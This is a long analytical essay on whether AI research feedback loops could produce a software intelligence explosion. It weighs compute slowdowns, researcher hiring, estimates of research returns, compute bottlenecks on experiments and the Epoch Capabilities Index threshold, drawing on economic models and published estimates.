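*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much such limits would slow AI progress. It measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time.

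Computing power matters twice in their model. A company with more of it can train bigger models, and it can also run more experiments, which lead to better algorithms. In the long run this gives

g_Y = γ · (1 + r) · g_C

Here g_Y is the growth rate of the time horizon, g_C is the growth rate of computing power, γ (gamma) is the elasticity of the time horizon to effective compute, and r is again the return to research. If γ is 0.45, as they estimate, and r is 0.95, each doubling of computing power eventually produces about 0.9 doublings of the time horizon.

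The growth rate of the time horizon is therefore proportional to that of computing power. Suppose computing power has been growing fourfold a year and the time horizon has been doubling every seven months, as it did from 2019 to 2025. If computing power then only doubles each year, its growth rate is halved, and the time horizon doubles every 14 months. Going from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a working month requires a little over seven doublings, which would take about four years at the old pace and nearly nine at the new one.

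Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's 2025 spending plan, in which growth in computing power slows from about 2028. AI that can succeed at one-month tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that can succeed at them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than on the old trend. More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown.

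They checked part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each of which uses the same algorithms at several sizes. The time horizon rose with computing power roughly as expected, though it levelled off somewhat for the biggest models. If this levelling off is real, the delays would be longer.

The more serious problem is that the main version of the model treats experiments as the only input to better algorithms, so neither human nor AI researchers can make up for missing chips. Adding human staff hardly changes the result, as halving the growth of computing power still reduces growth in the time horizon by about 45%. But the paper explicitly rules out a software-only intelligence explosion. The forecast is therefore a good guide to what happens if the research loop stays weak, but it provides no evidence about whether the loop will stay weak.

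Recent progress also fits the model poorly. Chan and colleagues note that the time horizon has been doubling about every three months, but the supply of computing power has not been growing twice as fast as before. Something besides computing power must have contributed, so assuming that the two grow in strict proportion probably overstates how much a slowdown in computing power growth would slow progress.

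### If the loop ran backwards

A market fall would first hit the AI companies that depend on new investment. If investors lost confidence and OpenAI could raise no more money, it would have to cut its costs by more than half once its reserves ran out. It would probably keep the computing power that serves paying customers and cut research, so its models would improve more slowly. It would also rent less from cloud companies, which would then order fewer chips. Chipmakers' shares would fall, making investors still more cautious, and the slower progress in AI would seem to justify their caution.

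On 4 December 2026, after reports about OpenAI's revenue, shares in the chip designer Nvidia fell by 8%, and those of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, fell by 12%. Nvidia had other troubles that week, including a hostile Senate hearing for its chief executive, so the OpenAI reports don't explain all of its fall. Anthropic's shares barely moved and were still 45% above their initial offering price. Investors seem to have worried more about who would earn the money and who could pay for chips than about whether AI was useful.

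Growth in computing power can slow sharply even if spending doesn't fall. If the installed stock of computing power has been growing 2.5-fold a year, the latest year's purchases make up 60% of it. If companies then keep buying the same amount of computing power every year, the stock grows by 60% in the first year, 38% in the second and 27% in the third. Under Whitfill and colleagues' rule, growth in the time horizon would fall to half its old rate in the first year and about a third in the second. Spending that levelled off at a trillion dollars a year would therefore be enough to end the investment loop's contribution to acceleration.

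A crash would leave a lot behind, however. After the internet bubble burst in 2000, other companies used the fibre-optic cables that bankrupt ones had laid. AI chips lose their value much faster than cables, but they would work for several more years, and the buildings and power connections would last longer. Companies with paying customers could rent chips cheaply. The trained models and the knowledge of how to build them would also survive.

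If investment crashed, the research loop could continue on existing chips, though fewer companies might have the money to use them for experiments. The crash would only delay a takeoff if the loop were strong enough to sustain itself, but it could stop the acceleration for years if the loop depended on a growing supply of chips.

The most informative figure will be the growth in AI revenue across the industry in 2027, compared with the 60% growth TrendForce expects in capital expenditure. If revenue triples again, customers will pay for a growing share of the chips, and the loop can continue until it reaches physical limits. If revenue grows by less than 60%, investors will have to cover a growing share, and the loop will last only as long as they are willing to.

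## Whether more researchers speed up progress

AI companies spend part of their money on researchers, and AI's success also draws new people into the field. This talent loop has already brought in thousands of people. But researchers take years to train, and doubling their number speeds up progress much less than one might expect.

### Bostrom's account of rising effort

Bostrom described this loop in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a chapter on how fast an intelligence explosion would be. He wrote the speed of progress as a fraction:

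rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of work that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. They correspond roughly to L^λ and A^β in Jones's equation.

According to *Timing and takeoff (75-80)*, a set of reading notes on the book, Bostrom expects optimisation power to rise during the transition, first because people work harder on AI when superintelligence seems within reach, and later because the system does more of the work itself. A breakthrough also attracts more people just after someone has found a method that works, when many easy improvements may still be left. If the breakthrough quadruples optimisation power while improvements become only twice as hard to find, progress doubles in speed.

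This effect is largest for a small project. A dozen people with a surprising result could have a thousand colleagues two years later, but a field that already employs many thousands can't grow by the same factor. Few people worked on general-purpose AI when Bostrom wrote, so much of the increase he predicted has probably happened already.

### How fast the companies have grown

During the hiring boom of 2023, Anthropic grew from 85 to 300 people in about a year and OpenAI from 375 to 770, according to Pasricha in *Pro Weekly*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), citing the company's securities filing, reports that Anthropic had about 5,300 employees by 30 September 2026. It has therefore grown roughly 2.6-fold a year since 2023. Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to nearly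 double its staff to 8,000 during 2026, so it has grown a little more than twofold a year. Both rates are within the two- to threefold range for the leading companies between 2023 and 2025.

However, many of these people aren't researchers. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found that research made up only 12% of open roles at Anthropic in March 2026 and 7% at OpenAI. Sales and related work made up 31% and 28%, after rising sharply over the previous year.

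The number of researchers may therefore have grown much more slowly than total staff. Suppose a company with 1,000 employees, 400 of them researchers, hires another 2,000 people, 12% of them researchers. Its staff triples, but its number of researchers rises only 1.6-fold, to 640. Job postings are a rough guide at best, because one posting can lead to ten hires or none, and many engineers also contribute to research.

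### Newcomers and people who change employers

In 2025 Meta started a hiring contest by offering leading researchers exceptionally large pay packages. When a researcher moves from OpenAI to Meta, the total number of researchers in the field stays the same. Keenable's *Frontier AI researcher moves since 2025* (2026) lists 33 moves between five leading laboratories, including Meta, from January 2025 to August 2026. The list covers only publicly reported moves, but it includes many of the people the companies competed hardest for.

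Such moves can still affect progress. Someone may bring useful ideas to a new employer, or get more chips there.

Conference submissions are a better sign of how many people are entering the field. NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, received about 9,500 papers in 2020 and about 21,600 in 2025, by its organisers' counts. Submissions therefore grew by about 18% a year, far more slowly than staff at the leading companies. This may overstate the growth in researchers, because AI has made papers easier to write. It may also miss some of them, since the leading companies now publish less of their work and programmers who move into AI may never submit a paper.

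High pay also suggests that suitable people are scarce. Anthropic's employees cost it $1.7 billion in one quarter, or about $107,000 per person per month (Kabir, 2026, *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*). Such pay should eventually attract more people into the field, but in the short run it mostly determines which company gets the people who already have the skills.

### Why doubling the staff doesn't double progress

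When a company doubles its research staff, some of the new people try ideas that colleagues are already testing, which is one reason λ is usually below 1. The average quality of its researchers may also fall, because a company that hires the best candidates first has to accept weaker ones later. Experienced researchers also spend time training and managing the newcomers.

New researchers also need chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. If the number of researchers doubles and the supply of chips doesn't, each researcher can run half as many experiments. Choosing experiments more carefully helps, but at some point researchers still have to wait for results.

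One can estimate the combined effect from what companies spend. If a company divides its budget sensibly, its last dollar on staff is worth as much as its last dollar on chips. A 1% increase in staff then raises research effort by 1% multiplied by the staff's share of the budget. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. With the other two-thirds going to computing power, research effort is

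L = H^(1/3) · E^(2/3)

where H is the number of human researchers and E is experimental compute. Doubling H multiplies L by 2^(1/3), so research effort rises by 26%.

Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research, r, at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling each year. With that value, doubling the staff once would eventually make algorithmic efficiency 26% higher than it would otherwise be, which is two and a half months of progress at a threefold improvement per year. If λ is 0.6, progress is about 15% faster when the new people start, but roughly half of that increase is gone after a year because the remaining problems are harder.

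A company has to keep hiring at a faster rate to sustain the faster pace. The table shows the long-run effects of changing the growth of staff or chips.

| Growth in researchers per year | Growth in experimental compute per year | Improvement in algorithms per year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 times | 3 times |
| 1.5 times | 3 times | 2.4 times |
| None | 3 times | 2.1 times |
| 3 times | None | 1.4 times |

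The second row comes from 1.5^(1/3) · 3^(2/3), which is about 2.4. It describes a plausible future in which companies run short of people before they run short of chips. OpenAI, for example, expected to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. In that future, slower hiring would noticeably reduce progress, but algorithms would still improve about twofold a year even if hiring stopped.

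The one-third share is uncertain. Anthropic's quarterly pay bill was only about a sixth of the nearly $10 billion it spent on computing in the third quarter of 2026, which would make labour 15% of the two combined. At that share, doubling the staff would raise research effort by only 11%. But the pay bill includes salespeople, and the computing bill includes serving customers, so neither figure is a good measure of research spending.

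The threefold rate is also at the low end of recent estimates, which go up to tenfold a year. The formula assumes that extra people can partly make up for a shortage of chips, which may be too optimistic. To learn more cheaply, Cunningham and colleagues propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

### Why the loop fades with people and might not with AI

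Suppose the number of researchers doubles every time algorithmic efficiency doubles, which fits a period in which both were tripling each year. By the same numbers as above, doubling the staff produces a third of a doubling of research effort and, with r at 1, a third of a doubling of efficiency. The talent loop therefore has a strength of about one third, so it increases an initial gain by about half and then fades.

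This overstates the loop's strength, because it attributes all the growth in staff to better algorithms, including growth that came from bigger models and readily available funding. For the talent loop to sustain an acceleration by itself, staff would have to double three times each time efficiency doubled.

The supply of people would run out long before that. If Anthropic's staff tripled every year for another five years, it would have about 1.3 million employees. It could hire some of them from other industries, but training more specialists takes time. A student who started a doctorate in 2023 because of ChatGPT's success will finish around 2028. Davidson's median estimate in 2023 was that a takeoff would last three years. Most people who started a doctorate because of such a takeoff would graduate after it was over.

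On its own, the talent loop can produce a burst of progress, and may already have done so, but it can't produce a runaway. Bostrom's account doesn't depend on the loop producing one, since he expects the AI system itself to take over the work later.

A company can copy AI researchers, so the supply of trained people would no longer limit how many researchers it has. Each copy would be as capable as the original without needing years of training. Duplicated work might be a bigger problem than with human researchers, because copies of one model are likely to have similar ideas and make similar mistakes. The copies would also use chips that could otherwise run experiments.

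Companies are already moving in this direction. In a July 2026 statement quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said the share of its research computing power used to run coding AI internally had grown 100-fold in six months. The increase is so large partly because the share must have started at 1% or less. Even so, no company could have expanded its human staff nearly that fast. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to use AI to improve AI.

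People still limit how much the copies can do. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026), by Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, reports that in August 2026 AI agents working interactively with Anthropic's staff logged six times as many hours as the staff did. In the company's research organisation the ratio was 19 to 1, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. An hour of an agent's time may be worth much less than an hour of a researcher's, so these ratios don't mean that Anthropic has gained six or nineteen extra workers for each person.

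Someone also has to tell the agents what to do and check the results. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that waiting for human input causes 80% of the delays in Claude's sessions. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Employees now spend about 22% of their time managing agents, more than twice the share a year earlier, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026).

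Copying AI agents removes the limit set by the number of people only to the extent that the copies can work without supervision. If each agent needs ten minutes of a person's attention for every hour it works, one person can supervise six agents, and a company that wants twice as many agents needs twice as many people. If the agents improve until they need only one minute per hour, the same person can supervise 60.

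### Whether companies are hiring fewer people

Anthropic's study also found that since early 2025 the share of junior people among its new technical employees has fallen from 27% to 9%, and their share of all its technical staff from 21% to 14%. *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that in an internal survey in April 2026, about a third of Anthropic's machine-learning managers and a fifth of its software managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI.

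But Anthropic's staff tripled in a year, and its number of technical jobs is still growing, according to the same article. If technical staff also tripled while the junior share fell from 21% to 14%, the number of juniors doubled. AI seems to have reduced the number of people Anthropic needs for a given amount of work, while the amount of work has grown faster.

The junior share might have fallen even without AI, because a company that has become rich and famous can attract more experienced people. But Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) points out that job postings for juniors have fallen especially sharply since December 2025, and the managers' answers also suggest that AI is at least part of the cause. Still, Anthropic sells the product whose effects it measured. Bot Mutiny notes that outside researchers questioned the motives behind the study and its framing, shortly before Anthropic's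 expected stock market listing.

If other companies follow, fewer juniors will get the practice that turns them into senior researchers. This would eventually weaken the human talent loop, which would matter most if AI needs experienced supervisors for longer than the companies expect.

### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence would come from a company whose number of researchers grew by half or less each year while its experimental compute kept tripling. If human researchers still mattered as much as in the worked example, the company's algorithmic efficiency should grow about a fifth more slowly.

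Outsiders can see only part of the evidence. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI, which should show when research hiring slows but not how many researchers the companies have. Estimates of algorithmic progress range from threefold to tenfold a year, so outsiders could easily miss a 20% slowdown, which would take more than a year to appear in full. The companies could settle the question by publishing how many researchers they employ and how fast their algorithms improve. If algorithms kept improving as fast as before through two or three years of slow hiring, with no faster growth in chips, AI would be doing the work of the researchers the companies hadn't hired.

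## Whether research returns and computing power allow runaway progress

AI could do the work of the researchers that companies can't hire. But with a fixed stock of chips, this leads to runaway progress only if the return to research, r, is above 1. Even a high r might not be enough if the AI researchers run short of computing power for their experiments.

### Estimates of r

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two other economists compared how fast research effort and its results grew in the United States. Between 1948 and 2014, research effort grew by about 5% a year, doubling almost five times. Productivity, the output the economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, grew by only 1.4% a year, doubling one and a third times. The economists estimated r at about 0.32, far too low for a research loop to sustain itself.

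That estimate is uncertain. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) fitted Jones's equation to the same data and got about 0.25, but couldn't rule out that λ was zero, which would mean that research effort made no difference to productivity. Effort and productivity both rose so steadily that 66 years of data are about as useful for estimating λ and β separately as three independent years would be. This dataset therefore provides little support for the common belief that research drives productivity.

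Erdil and colleagues also estimated r for five kinds of software.

| Software | Period | Efficiency doubled about every | Central estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers (which check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold) | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
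| Linear programming (a method for finding the best plan within given limits) | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Chess (the program Stockfish) | 2013–2024 | 1.5 years | 0.8 | roughly 0.6 to 1.1 |

Four of the central estimates are above 1, but only the range for SAT solvers excludes values below 1. Chess has the lowest estimate and by far the best data, with 255 measurements of Stockfish's strength and a daily count of the tests its developers ran.

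The other four fields each had only one figure for progress over the whole period, and research effort was measured by the number of people who had published papers on the subject. The figure for SAT solvers is especially rough. It combines a remark in a paper's abstract, that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware, with the rule of thumb that hardware efficiency doubles every two years.

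Other research relies on these few numbers. *GATE* (2025), an economic simulation of AI automation to which Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho also contributed, sets the return to software research at 1.25 based on their survey. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the same survey to argue that runaway software progress is plausible and that people should prepare for it. That seems a fair reading of the survey, but it adds no new evidence.

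In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson gave most weight to image recognition, the field closest to modern AI. They raised the estimate because it left out improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better scaffolds, and because it counted more efficient training but not new abilities. They thought correcting each omission might double r, and settled on a range of about 1 to 4. They then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had a growing supply of chips and the AI researchers in their scenario would not. All three adjustments are informed guesses, and together they affect the result more than the initial measurement does.

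Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for language models using two measures of research effort. Counting papers gave a central estimate even higher than for image recognition. The second measure was based on OpenAI, whose computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff 2.3-fold between 2022 and 2025. If computing power counts for two-thirds of research effort, effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Algorithmic efficiency grew about threefold a year, which gives an r of 0.96.

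Neither measure is satisfactory. Language models use ideas from other fields, such as "residual connections", a way of linking a network's layers that became popular in image recognition, and a measure based on language papers omits that work. OpenAI's budget likewise omits the academic research that OpenAI builds on. Academic effort probably grew more slowly than OpenAI's, so including it would raise r.

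### Whether thinking can replace experiments

Suppose a company suddenly has a million AI researchers but no additional chips. If they can make progress by thinking harder about each experiment, the shortage of chips will only slow them down, but if every idea needs a test on a large model, most of them will spend their time waiting for chips.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily thinking can replace experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) worked out what a software-only explosion would require at different values of σ if computing power for experiments stays fixed.

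| How easily thinking replaces experiments | What a software-only explosion requires |
|---|---|
| Easily (σ above 1) | r above 1 |
| Moderately (σ equal to 1), with experiments counting for two-thirds of research effort | r above 3 |
| With difficulty (σ below 1) | Ideas that get easier to find over time (β below 0) |

The last requirement is very unlikely to hold. If ideas got easier to find, a constant number of human researchers could already have produced an explosion without AI. The requirement in the middle row is also demanding. Ho and Whitfill point out that it amounts to dividing every estimate of r by three, which brings all of their estimates below 1.

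Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If the companies responded by buying far more computing power per employee, that suggests one can replace the other. Whitfill and Wu found that when pay rose by 1% relative to the price of computing power, companies used about 2.6% more computing power per employee. This gives a σ of about 2.6, which means the two are good substitutes.

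Then they counted experiments instead of computing power. Leading models keep growing, so an experiment at close to their size needs more computing power every year. With this change, the same data gave a σ of −0.1. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

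The same purchases of computing power can support opposite conclusions. Suppose the price of computing power halves, but testing an idea on the newest model takes four times as much of it, so each test costs twice as much. A company that then buys more computing power per researcher might be switching to an input that has become cheaper, or it might be paying more for tests because its researchers can't do without them.

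The data are too limited to show which description is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and had to estimate many of the wages and chip prices. They also had no record of how much computing power went to research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training. Under this assumption, the number of full-size experiments a company could run never changes, even though the second estimate is about that number. OpenAI's actual ratio may have been very different. An estimated 90% of its research computing power went to experiments in 2024, nine times as much as went to final training runs.

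The estimate of 2.6 isn't very stable either. It falls to 1.5 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.9 with a different way of calculating chip prices.

Even a σ below 1 doesn't rule out a large increase in speed, because the shortage of experiments may take a long time to bite. If the number of AI researchers became unlimited and the number of experiments stayed the same, research effort would rise by a factor of

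(1 / k)^(σ/(1−σ))

where k is the share of research effort that experiments account for at the start. This is the same formula as for Jones's weak links when people and machines stay at their current tasks.

| σ | Limit if experiments start at half of research effort | Limit if they start at two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.35 times | 1.2 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times | 8 times |
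| 0.9 | 512 times | 38 times |

Davidson's post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* discusses the case where σ is 0.83. Even an unlimited supply of vastly superhuman AIs would then make software progress only about 30 times as fast, though most people would still consider thirty years of progress in one year a sudden takeoff. If σ were 0.3, the compute bottleneck would be severe from the start.

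### Ways around a shortage of experiments

Better algorithms let both AI researchers and experiments run on less computing power. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Research effort then doubles whatever the value of σ, and the condition for an explosion is again that r exceeds 1. Eth and Davidson write that if someone could train a model like GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that size.

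This answer fails if researchers need to test ideas on models as large as the newest one. The company will use better algorithms to make its newest model more capable, not smaller. A full-size training run will then take as much computing power as before, so the same chips can't do more of these runs. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments.

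The evidence is mixed on whether small experiments can show what will happen at large scale. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Predicting how a known method will perform in a bigger model may well be easier than telling which new methods will still work there.

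AI researchers could also choose their experiments better. Eth and Davidson suggest that these researchers could find bugs before a run starts, stop it as soon as the answer is clear, and compare each result with every earlier one. This would help only up to a point. If half of today's experiments are wasted, eliminating the waste would double the number of useful ones, but only once. To keep up with a workforce that doubles every few months, the AI researchers would have to keep learning more from each experiment.

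They could also work on scaffolds, prompts and fine-tuning, which need few large experiments.

History gives some reason to doubt a very low σ. Computing power per researcher has changed by several factors of ten, and progress hasn't stopped for lack of computing power or researchers. This is a good argument against the view that raw computing power strictly limits progress, but it is weaker if progress depends on the number of full-size experiments, because that number has changed much less.

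### Gains that depend on bigger training runs

The supply of chips might limit progress even if AI researchers could run all the experiments they wanted, because some algorithms give their full benefit only in a large training run.

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the training efficiency of language models had risen about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or nearly threefold each year. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which inventions were responsible. They replaced the newer parts of a small modern language model with older ones and measured how much more computing power it needed to perform equally well.

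Most of the parts made less than a twofold difference. Together, the tested changes since the LSTM, the leading design before 2017, cut the computing power needed by a factor of about 8. Published estimates for other improvements, including better data, brought the total reduction to 76-fold, leaving a factor of nearly 300 unexplained.

They found most of it by training models of several sizes. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 8 times less computing power than an LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better one. If this trend continues up to the scale of 2023's training runs, the Transformer's advantage grows to 352-fold. A better way of dividing computing power between model size and training data contributes another factor of 3.7, and everything else contributes about 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to roughly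 3,400, which is much closer to 22,000. The Transformer and the better division account for 88% of the doublings in that product.

Some of the measured progress therefore comes from using old inventions on a larger scale. Suppose a company builds a bigger model every year with the same design, a Transformer with one extra feature that makes it twice as efficient. The efficiency of its models rises by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer because nobody has invented anything new.

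If training runs stopped growing, the part of progress that depends on their growth would stop too, however many AI researchers there were. Estimates of r that attribute all progress to research effort are therefore too high for a company with a fixed stock of chips.

The size of the overestimate is hard to determine. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer was already 77 times as efficient as an LSTM in training runs of 2017, the year it appeared, and that larger runs have since raised its advantage to 352 times. That is about six doublings from the invention itself and two from the later growth in training runs, so the field would have gained most of the doublings without that growth. However, researchers with fewer chips might have missed the invention altogether, because its advantage looks modest in a small experiment.

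The extrapolation is also very long. The largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, the numbers that a model learns, while leading models have many billions. Ho notes that the results stretch across about five orders of magnitude in computing power. His own study of published language models had found almost no effect of this kind, though it relied on statistics rather than controlled experiments. He also points out that models improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily.

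Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the worst case with the equation

C = min(A, T) · T

where C is capability and T is training compute. Better algorithms raise capability until A is as large as T. After that they make no difference until the company can afford a bigger training run.

But they also offer an explanation that makes an explosion more plausible. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit huge training runs because companies kept paying for such runs. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would look for algorithms that make the most of those chips, as academics with small budgets already do. Economists call this directed technical change.

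Ho doubts that such algorithms are easy to find, since people would probably have found them by now. Eth and Davidson also note, against their own conclusion, that each new scale may have offered new easy gains, which would run out faster if the scale stayed the same. Ho leans against an explosion because he expects computing power to be a serious bottleneck, but he gives about a 15% chance that software could improve 100,000-fold in a year after automation.

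### Whether the loop is already strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out how close the research loop is to sustaining itself without modelling every bottleneck. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, and multiplied three quantities:

r · u · 6.5 > 1

Here u is the proportional rise in research effort from one more ECI point. The 6.5 is the number of ECI points a model gains when effective compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), so a doubling adds about 4.5 points.

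They estimate that r is 1, since efficiency and research effort both grow threefold a year. At that value, the condition holds if u is above 1/6.5, or about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so replacing the older model with the newer one would have to raise a company's research effort by more than 15%.

The estimate of the actual value comes from comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. It assumes that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of that period and made them four times as productive by the end, as Anthropic's staff reported in a survey. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% per point. These figures give the loop a strength of 0.56, so feedback a little more than doubles any initial gain and then fades.

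This verdict depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. The paper also lists Ho's estimate that software now improves tenfold a year, but doesn't use it in the calculation. The table does so, and also varies the growth of research effort. (These recalculations aren't in the paper.)

| Yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | r | Rise in research effort needed per ECI point |
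|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 times | 0.6 | 24% |
| 3 times | 3 times | 1 | 15% |
| 10 times | 3 times | 2.1 | 7% |
| 10 times | 5 times | 1.4 | 11% |
| 10 times | 10 times | 1 | 15% |

With tenfold progress and threefold growth in effort, the threshold falls to about 7%. The estimated 9% is above that, so the loop would already sustain itself, with a strength of 1.2.

Ho's estimate is a best guess that covers all stages of training, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 50-fold. It may describe a more recent period than the threefold growth in research effort does. OpenAI and others have been using far more AI in their research lately. If their total research effort now grows fivefold a year, the threshold is 11%, and the loop fades again.

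Outsiders can't easily tell which rate is right, because little public data exists on the training compute of models released since 2024. Either rate could produce a similar rise in scores. The ECI would rise by about 15 points a year with a tenfold gain in efficiency and no growth in training compute, and by about 16 with a threefold gain in efficiency and a fourfold increase in training compute.

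The method used to estimate r can also skew the result. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort works when both have been steady for a long time. Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network. Erdil and colleagues found that this shortcut gives an r of 2.4 for Stockfish, about three times their more careful estimate.

But the 9% is probably too high. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and even if engineers did become four times as productive, research effort would rise by less, because research also needs experiments. If human labour counts for a third of research effort, making it four times as productive raises total effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3% per ECI point. That is below the threshold in every row of the table. Even with r at 2.1, engineers would have to become more than 30 times as productive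 over those 16 points for the loop to sustain itself.

The tenfold estimate therefore changes the conclusion only if we accept the engineers' answers as given. A plausible correction restores the original conclusion. That correction may be too large, because AI can also help choose experiments, and the figure of a third is rough.

An average can also hide a recent change. Suppose engineers' productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four. The average gain would still be 9% per point, but the gain over the last four would be about 17% per point, above the original threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to be growing, and note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

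One reason the feedback loop between AI progress and AI research might grow stronger is that better AI can take over more kinds of work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates this effect from that of running more AI researchers on the same chips. In its model, technological progress increases the amount of AI research per chip and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. But the model leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, so it can't show whether the loop would overcome them.

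Another way to check u is to estimate it from the share of research spending that goes on running AI. Older studies of the trade-off between a better model and more copies of the same one imply that one ECI point is worth about 15–30% more copies. Multiplying that figure by AI's share of spending gives u. With r at 1, AI would have to account for at least half of research spending to reach the 15% threshold. With r at 2.1, a quarter might be enough. Companies don't publish this share, though it would be one of the most useful numbers they could release.

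### Growth spurts

The loop could also exceed the threshold only temporarily, if AI quickly improves the parts of AI development whose results a computer can check but barely improves the rest.

Suppose half the cost of training a model comes from a part of the process that AI can improve by itself, and half from a part that it can't. Efficiency then changes as follows.

| Improvement in the easy part | Total training cost | Overall gain in efficiency | Easy part's share of remaining cost |
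|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | none | 50% |
| 2 times | 75 | 1.3 times | 33% |
| 10 times | 55 | 1.8 times | 9% |
| 100 times | 50.5 | 1.98 times | 1% |

Early on, each improvement makes a clear difference and frees resources for the next one. Once the AI does the easy part of the job ten times as efficiently, doubling its efficiency again saves less than 5% of the resources the whole job originally took. The AI may still be getting better at the easy part, but there is hardly anything left to gain from it.

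An experiment by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, shows a similar pattern on a small scale. According to Cunningham and colleagues, METR asked AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. The agents found the first improvements cheaply but more or less stopped making progress after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. People cost more at the start, an estimated $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, but kept finding improvements for longer. The agents' result comes from a single run, and newer models may get further before they stall.

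A spurt might still have lasting effects. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an AI good only at narrow optimisation could stumble on a method that lets models learn from much less data or keep learning while in use. That could help with the parts of research that had been limiting progress, so the acceleration might continue.

### Experiments that could settle the matter

Ho and Whitfill think that further analysis of the existing data won't narrow the disagreement much, and propose experiments instead. One would measure how much progress comes from better data. A laboratory could compare models trained with every combination of old and new algorithms and old and new data. If most of the gain came from data, AI researchers would need to be good at producing it, and estimates based on counting algorithm researchers would be less relevant.

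Another approach is to give researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and see how many useful improvements they find. The table shows the expected results at three values of σ, assuming experiments normally account for two-thirds of research effort.

| σ | Research effort with a tenth of the computing power | Research effort with 100 times as much thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 32% of normal | 20 times normal |
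| 1 | 22% of normal | 4.6 times normal |
| Near 0 | 10% of normal | about normal |

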